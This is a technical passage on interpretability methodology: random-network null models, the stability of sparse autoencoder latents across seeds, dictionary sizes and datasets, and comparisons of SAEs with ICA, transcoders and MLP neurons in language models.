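Heymann tested the HIV images by running the same analysis on noise, which contains no molecule. In a more famous example from brain research, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Their software divided the scan into small cubes called voxels and tested each one for a change in signal while a photograph was shown.

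Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a significance threshold of 1 in 1,000, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. With that many tests, chance alone should produce about eight. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no significant voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

The correction was standard and came with every major software package, but many researchers didn't use it. In a longer version of the report, Bennett and colleagues counted the relevant articles in five journals from 2008 and found that between 60% and 75% had used a correction. *Go Figure*, a paper on images in neuroscience, points out that the salmon study's only message was that researchers should correct for multiple tests, and that people who cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable, as many do, are misreading it.

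*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. The system is usually a network with random weights, which serves as a null model, a comparison case without the structure researchers are looking for. This idea predates SAEs. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a network's answer, can still look plausible when the network's weights are random. The same year, Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations, can also do well on random networks.

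The paper's remedy is a statistical test. The researcher computes a score on the trained network and on B random ones, and counts how many of the random networks do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 networks can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

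In one example, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early language model from Google. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. In another, probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word such as "wonderful" already reveals a good deal about sentiment and grammar, and much of this survives a pass through random layers. The comparison separates what the trained network adds from what was already in the text.

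### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried out this check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

- The trained model.
- A model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and spread.
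- A model randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token on entry.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

They trained TopK SAEs on the activations of each version. A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and used each label to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the right ones for that latent.

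In the largest model, the label scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but the gap was narrower in larger models. A high average label score is therefore poor evidence that a large model has *learned* the concepts in the labels.

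The latents themselves were different, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the random networks the entropy tended to be low, so most latents stood for one token or a few. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy too, but it revealed a difference that the label scores had missed.

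It isn't strange that a random network should yield latents with good labels. Text already has a sparse structure, because any particular word is absent from most passages. Suppose that a token's embedding is a sum of two directions, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂)

The strengths are unchanged even though the directions are different, so an SAE may be able to find the same structure again. A real network also contains nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a nonlinear step produced outputs that looked even sparser than their inputs. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve the structure of text or add apparent structure of their own.

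The label "the word 'dog'" may accurately describe a latent found in a random network, since the network's activations do distinguish "dog" from other words. Whether the latent counts as a feature of the network depends on whether representing something requires having learned it. Either way, it would be a mistake to infer from the good label that training had put the concept there.

### SAEs with random parts

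Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the model, as Heap and colleagues had done. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training adjusted only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

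If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the fully trained SAE should win easily. But the best restricted versions came close:

- On labels they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.
- On probing, with only the best single latent for each concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72.
- On editing they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test swaps latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, but still says that people there speak French.

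Each figure is for whichever restricted version did best on that score. For one design, BatchTopK, no single version kept up on every score.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also made 30 comparisons for each score across several layers, models and designs, with three seeds each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Full training therefore usually helps, though often by less than one would hope.

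The restricted versions could also still learn. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that value. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would take substantial learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31. The probing score then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of their result holds despite this objection.

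In the version with a frozen decoder, training could still shape the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. Label and probing scores depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, so they can be legitimately high even if the decoder is random. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairer test for labels, and it scored much lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

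Probing has another weakness, similar to the one in the salmon study. Some of the 73,728 latents will match a concept such as sentiment by chance, and the test selects the best match, so part of the score reflects the size of the dictionary.

TopK did no better than the other designs in this experiment, since its restricted versions also scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success with planted features was an artifact of the simple setup. They may be right, but their evidence is weak, because we can't use these scores to show that TopK failed to find the model's features if we can't tell from them whether any SAE has found them.

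### Are the latents at fault, or the scores?

Both groups criticize the metrics used to evaluate SAEs. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues say that their results are not a verdict against SAEs. A poor metric can give good and bad dictionaries similar scores, so similar scores don't show that the dictionaries are equally good.

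Better-targeted tests have separated trained networks from random ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. In chess, researchers can compare each latent with the actual position on the board. Heap and colleagues, who cite this work, argue that chess differs from language because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, as most words are. This limits how far the result applies to language, but it also suggests that a good test should look for properties that take several steps to work out. A random network is much less likely to yield these than to pass along properties already plain in its input, such as which word it received.

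Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one, which fits the gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. Neither result supports relying on the label score for large models, where the scores of trained and random models overlapped most.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four failure modes. The examples in the table come from the cases described so far.

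| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or the analyst ignores the number of tests | The salmon's 16 voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | One straight direction for a concept that lies on a circle |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different three-latent dictionaries for the days of the week |
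| Mismatch between measure and claim | The score measures something other than what the researcher claims | A good label taken as proof that the model learned the concept |

Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and null models can expose much of the mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deeper problem and also affects causal methods, some of which can produce explanations for random networks. Some researchers would answer that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will remove it. The paper's response is that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical controls.

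A null model cannot solve non-identifiability, because it compares a trained network with a random one rather than comparing explanations with each other. The seven equally good dictionaries for the days of the week might all beat a random network by the same margin, and a researcher would still have no reason to prefer the one with a latent for the weekend.

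## Repeating the same analysis with another seed, size or dataset

Training a second SAE on the same activations directly tests whether more than one dictionary fits them. If the second dictionary contains different latents, some of the latents in the first depended on something other than the model. Researchers have repeated the analysis with different seeds, numbers of latents and training text.

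### How to compare two dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so two dictionaries could be identical except for the numbering. Before comparing two SAEs, researchers have to pair up their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. One-to-one matching gives each latent exactly one partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if that latent already has a partner.

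Suppose that the first run has latents p and q, the second has r and s, and their cosine similarities are as follows:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| q | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both p and q with r. One-to-one matching pairs p with r and q with s, because that gives a higher total similarity (0.9 + 0.3) than the reverse (0.2 + 0.8). If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, both latents have a match under the first method, but only p does under the second. The choice of method matters little with real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same result with both, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

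Most studies use the threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. That is still a much closer match than chance would produce in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. The best match among 32,768 random directions there would typically reach only about 0.15. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings by having a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how alike the labels of paired latents were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

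Researchers can compare latents by their encoder weights or their decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if both comparisons match it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B model, shared 30%.

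They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So the latents must differ greatly in reproducibility, with some returning in almost every run and others in almost none.

A good label doesn't show whether a latent found in only one run is an accident of that run or matches a real feature that the other run missed. One latent in the first run fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label, so the Supreme Court latent could be either. Shared latents had better labels on average, but many of the unshared ones were also interpretable.

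The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, found that different runs shared over 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

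Paulo and Belrose also warn about the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Another group had used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents in neighbouring layers, with encouraging results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. SAEs of the same size that start from the same seed begin with the same random directions. If training leaves some trace of those directions, the finished dictionaries will look more alike than independent ones would, which may partly explain the good matches between layers.

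### Which latents come back

With only a few runs, it is hard to tell a latent that returns half the time from one that nearly always does. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in a chosen run they calculated

reappearance rate = (number of other runs with a matching latent) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer.

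The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels tended to concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran". Labels of stable latents more often concerned phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" or words that express uncertainty. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

Unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, which more than offset the difference in how often the two kinds fire. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and had only a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did far more damage. Unstable latents are therefore less of a concern for someone who wants an overall picture of a layer.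 But these results are averages over ordinary text, and an unstable latent could still matter a great deal on a few unusual inputs.

Many unstable latents seem to come from different ways of dividing the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run lie largely within a lower-dimensional subspace. This subspace fitted the unstable latents from another run nearly as well as those from its own run.

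To show how this could happen, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 directions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs recovered the same plane but divided it differently, much like the rotated dictionaries for points spread evenly around a circle.

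The real subspaces are much bigger than a plane, though. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable latents filled about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A subspace that large would capture about 60% of a random direction's squared length, so some of the overlap between runs is unsurprising. They present the plane as one possible cause of unstable latents and don't claim it explains all of them.

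Their most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. SAEs trained on it could still get high label scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but most of their latents did not reappear from run to run. Repeating the analysis therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the label scores did not reliably do.

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in other runs. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of several settings and called a latent stable if both of the other runs contained a match. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

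Crowded latents were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They had thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would allow many equally good arrangements. Given one stable and one unstable latent, picking the more crowded one identifies the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for picking the one that fires more often.

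A latent in a crowded region has many directions near it, so it could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues ruled this out by comparing when the latents fired. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best candidate had a correlation of 0.03 or less.

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that appear in every dictionary, and that isolated latents may arise by chance from the initialization. Another explanation is that SAE training splits common concepts into many similar latents, as it did with base64 text, in much the same way each time. In that case, a crowded latent could be both reproducible and an artifact of SAE training.

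### Why the headline figures differ

The published figures for agreement between runs range from very poor to rather good, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Share of latents matched in one other run, by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | The same | 42% |
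| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average chance of a match in another run, by decoder only | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Share of latents matched in both other runs, by decoder only | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average cosine similarity of paired latents | 0.80 |

The figure from Song and colleagues looks like a rebuttal of Paulo and Belrose, and they do use it to argue that high consistency is achievable. But it is an average similarity and not a share of latents:

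consistency = (1/n) × (sum of |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)| over the n pairs)

where dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the directions of paired latents. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, the consistency would be 0.80 and every latent would pass the 0.7 threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the consistency would still be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass.

Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the ones with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a researcher would get from an arbitrary SAE. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most common ones 0.96, so a researcher looking for a rare concept can expect much less agreement than 0.80.

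Settings account for more of the differences. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. In the last case most latents never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so a description that uses 256 latents is hardly sparse, and sparsity is the main limit on the number of alternative dictionaries.

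The type of SAE matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, with about the same number of active latents:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

The more stable designs reconstructed the activations less well. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Many latents in their ReLU SAE rarely fired, which lowered its average consistency and may explain at least part of the conflict.

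When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so stopping training too early isn't the only cause of the disagreement.

Can a better design remove it? Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried limiting where the directions can go. They first summarised the activations of an image model by 32,000 representative points. Each direction in the dictionary then had to be a weighted average of those points, plus a small correction:

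d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + correction

Here each c is a representative point, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. On DINOv2, paired latents from different runs had an average similarity of 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.93 for the new design. Both explained about 89% of the variance.

Some of this improvement may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the representative points, not at a random position. If all the runs used the same points in the same order, they began with identical dictionaries, which raises the same worry as with Gemma Scope.

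A second test by Fel and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on agreement between runs. They made collages of known objects, ran them through four image models, and checked whether each object had a latent that detected it. The new design was correct about 94–96% of the time, compared with 81–83% for TopK. This is better evidence that the constraint helps, at least for images. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the design on text and could not get competitive reconstructions.

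### Changing the size of the dictionary

Unlike a different seed, which changes only the SAE's starting point, a different number of latents changes the task itself, because a larger dictionary has room for more specialised latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some size gives a "canonical" dictionary, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

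To test completeness, the researchers added single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now added twice. They can then swap in the new latent in place of its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

An SAE with 1,536 latents for GPT-2 had one for the phrase "make sure", and no latent in an SAE with 768 latents came close to it. The smaller SAE's reconstructions were also noticeably worse on text where this latent fired. In all, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Small SAEs therefore leave out some information altogether and describe other things more coarsely.

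Larger dictionaries have a different problem, because they have more room for merged latents like the earlier "question in French". Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would use two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, leaving no latent for "blue" alone.

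Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. They treated each direction as if it were an activation and trained the meta-SAE to rebuild it from about four of the meta-SAE's 2,304 latents. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

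A language model shown only descriptions of the pieces picked the latent they came from out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. So a larger dictionary consists partly of combinations of the latents in a smaller one.

This is good evidence that the Einstein latent in the dictionary can be divided further, but weaker evidence about GPT-2. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the pieces leave out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. Like any other SAE, a meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse sums, so its training would favor a split into pieces whether or not the model builds its representation of Einstein from them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that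 suits the task.

### Changing the training text

Dorrell's results imply that the best dictionary for a model depends on the text used to train the SAE. Other researchers have tested how much the text matters.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both used identical settings and 400 million tokens, but one was trained on general web text and the other on chat transcripts. The researchers took the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, a direction that earlier work had linked to refusal, and tried to rebuild it from as few latents as possible. They needed more than 32 latents from the web SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

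They also trained SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat transcripts reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this purpose. The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination, so the seed could account for some of the difference. But both SAEs trained on chat transcripts did better than the chat model's web-text SAE, which makes pure chance less likely. The researchers' explanation is that harmful requests are rare in web text, so an SAE gains little by using a latent to represent them.

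Fel and colleagues found that replacing or altering as little as 5% or 10% of the images led to instability similar to that from a new seed.

One way to avoid choosing a dataset is to train SAEs on text the model writes itself. Some outside text is unlike anything the model would produce, so the activations it causes may be unrepresentative. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) gave language models only the marker that begins a text, let them write freely, and trained SAEs on the results, using two seeds for this text and two for each of several outside datasets. The self-generated text made the dictionaries more consistent, according to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues. But a chat model given no prompt may rarely write a harmful request, so this approach could miss the same rare concepts that training on web text misses.

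The amount of training text has a separate effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The reconstructions were close to the reference almost from the start, but the latents were not. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction looked good would have stopped long before the latents stabilized.

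### Errors that every run repeats

If a latent appears in one run but not in the next, a researcher should not report it as a discovery about the model from the first run alone. It may still match a real feature. Song and colleagues showed this by giving SAEs 160 latents to find 80 features planted in the data. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the planted features, but the average similarity between dictionaries from different runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run could represent the same features in a slightly different way. A dictionary that is too small can also vary between runs even if its latents match real features, because each run may find a different subset of them.

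The opposite mistake is to treat a latent as real because it reappears in every run. Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so it gives the same directions every time, apart from their signs. It therefore does almost perfectly on a seed test, but it cannot undo superposition.

SAEs have shared biases of the same kind. The sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the seed, so if ten runs all have a latent for words starting with L that doesn't activate on "lion", their agreement is evidence about the penalty, not the model. Similarly, ten SAEs trained on web text may all lack a good latent for refusal.

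In their seed tests, Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match, so latents that count as stable in these studies might be less stable if the order also changed.

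## Different tools applied to the same model

An error that all SAEs share may not appear in a tool built on different assumptions, so comparing the two can reveal it. Culp recommended this kind of check for microscopes, and in 2026 several groups applied it to language models. They compared SAEs and transcoders with ICA, the model's neurons, and tools that divide up the activation space or the model's weights.

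### Independent component analysis and SAEs

Liu and Han ran ICA on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. For each layer they collected a million activations, scaled them all to the same length, subtracted the mean and evened out the variation between directions. After running ICA, they measured how far from bell-shaped the data were along each direction by its excess kurtosis:

excess kurtosis = (average of (z − z̄)⁴) / (average of (z − z̄)²)² − 3

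Here z is an activation's position along the direction, and z̄ is the average position. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0. If the position is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on all others, the excess kurtosis is about 95.

Random directions scored close to 0, SAE latent directions well above it, and ICA directions highest. Nobody trains SAEs to maximise kurtosis, so SAEs and ICA seem to favour the same sort of direction. This similarity also makes them less independent than two microscopes that rely on unrelated physics. For example, both assume that concepts lie along straight lines.

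For each ICA direction, Liu and Han looked for the most similar latent in a public SAE for the same layer. The table gives the absolute cosine similarities for the directions they sampled for human inspection.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The lowest figures are no better than chance. The medians are far above chance but well short of the usual threshold of 0.7. The tools could still agree despite a median of 0.44, because ICA returns at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions, while an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents. If an ICA direction were an equal blend of five perpendicular SAE directions, its similarity to each would be 1/√5, or about 0.45. The SAE would then represent the whole ICA direction, split across five latents.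 Liu and Han compared each ICA direction with single latents, so a low similarity in their results could mean either that the direction is a blend of latents or that the SAE missed it.

The tools also gave different results on the same sentence, in which a woman stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. The strongest SAE latents mostly peaked on a single word or a very short span. Several ICA directions stayed active across related words, and some followed the financial theme through "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". A researcher using the SAE would probably report several narrow concepts, and one using ICA would report a financial topic. The SAE's sparsity constraint favors short bursts of activity, so the narrowness may come from the tool. But the broad theme could equally come from ICA compressing many features into a few hundred directions.

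ICA directions are easy to label. Experts labelled 150 randomly chosen ones and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 labels with prompts that should or should not activate the direction, and found 121 fully supported and six partly supported. The audit covered only ICA, so it doesn't show which tool has clearer output.

On SAEBench, classifiers limited to a few ICA directions recognised topics such as world news about as well as classifiers limited to the same number of SAE latents, and better than those using PCA. In an editing test, removing a few ICA directions disrupted a chosen topic more selectively than removing the same number of SAE latents. When more were removed, SAEs did as well as ICA, and in some cases better. These scores are a good reason to try ICA first, since it takes much less compute. But they are weak evidence that the two tools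 found the same concepts, because Korznikov and colleagues got similar scores from SAEs with partly random weights.

### Transcoders and the model's own neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of a transcoder's most active latents are close copies of neurons.

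The neurons are in the part of each layer known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is also the part that these transcoders imitate. In recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the input x:

activation = σ(g) × u, with g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Strong activations therefore mostly occur when g is positive, while u can have either sign. The neuron responds most to the direction w_up + w_gate when u is positive, and to w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski count these two cases as separate units, so the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units, each with an input direction and an output direction.

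The paper calls a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder row has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with a single neuron's input direction and its decoder direction is equally close to the same neuron's output direction. Some of the paper's counts use a threshold of 0.6 instead. "Neuron-aligned latents" is a clearer name, because these are latents that copy neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the second half of each model, neuron-aligned latents made up between 4% and 31% of the dictionary but between 14% and 59% of the latents active on a typical token. They made up more than half of the active latents in seven of the 13 transcoders. On average, they fired more than ten times as often as the other latents.

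The next test compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. For any input, the Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input number on each output number. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The similarity stayed at about 0.3 when the researchers used only the neuron-aligned latents, and fell to about 0.05 when they used only the others.

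The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a latent that copies an active neuron must match part of it. A latent that represents a real combination of neurons should also match part of it, but the remaining latents hardly did. This is good evidence that those latents reproduce the layer's output without reproducing how the layer computes it, at least for small changes to its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger changes this way.

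They also repeated Paulo and Belrose's seed test on pairs of TopK transcoders, matching latents by both encoder and decoder.

| Dictionary size | Shared between seeds | Neuron-aligned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

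A dictionary of a million latents thus shared only 22,000 with its twin. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that this is close to the 20,480 units they count in the MLP. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because fewer than half of the 22,000 match a neuron. In the smallest dictionary, more than three-quarters of the shared latents match one.

In TopK transcoders, many of the other latents had hardly moved during training. Their encoder rows had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, compared with about 0 for neuron-aligned latents. To test how much the starting point mattered, Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder rows to neurons' input directions plus a little noise, and otherwise trained the transcoder as usual. The share of latents whose encoder row had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner.

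The loss therefore doesn't determine where most encoder rows end up, and a different starting point can give a very different dictionary that fits equally well. Random starting directions also partly survived training, so this does not show that neurons are the right units. The 92% figure uses a loose criterion, requiring only moderate similarity and only at the encoder. Under the definition that requires a close match to one neuron at both the encoder and the decoder, 69% of the latents in such a dictionary did not qualify.

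### What transcoders find that neurons lack

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also contains evidence against its own thesis. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and picked the single neuron and the single latent in the first six layers that best detected each pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the chosen neuron. Classifiers that combined eight neurons still detected the pairs very well, so the neurons together encoded the pairs even though no single neuron was devoted to one.

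How many pairs a transcoder finds depends heavily on its training. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with a plain TopK one. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this gap mainly to inductive bias. It's also unclear whether the model treats a pair such as "social security" as a unit. A transcoder with 262,000 latents might lower its loss by giving a common pair its own latent, even if the model does nothing special with the pair.

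When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each had several meanings were active in one layer. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Transcoders are meant to separate meanings in this way, but this is a single example.

The type of transcoder also matters. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents shared about 67,000 between seeds, of which at most 13,000 were neuron-aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the remaining 54,000 or more. Their conclusion that little besides neuron copies is reproducible therefore holds for the TopK transcoders they trained, but not for transcoders in general.

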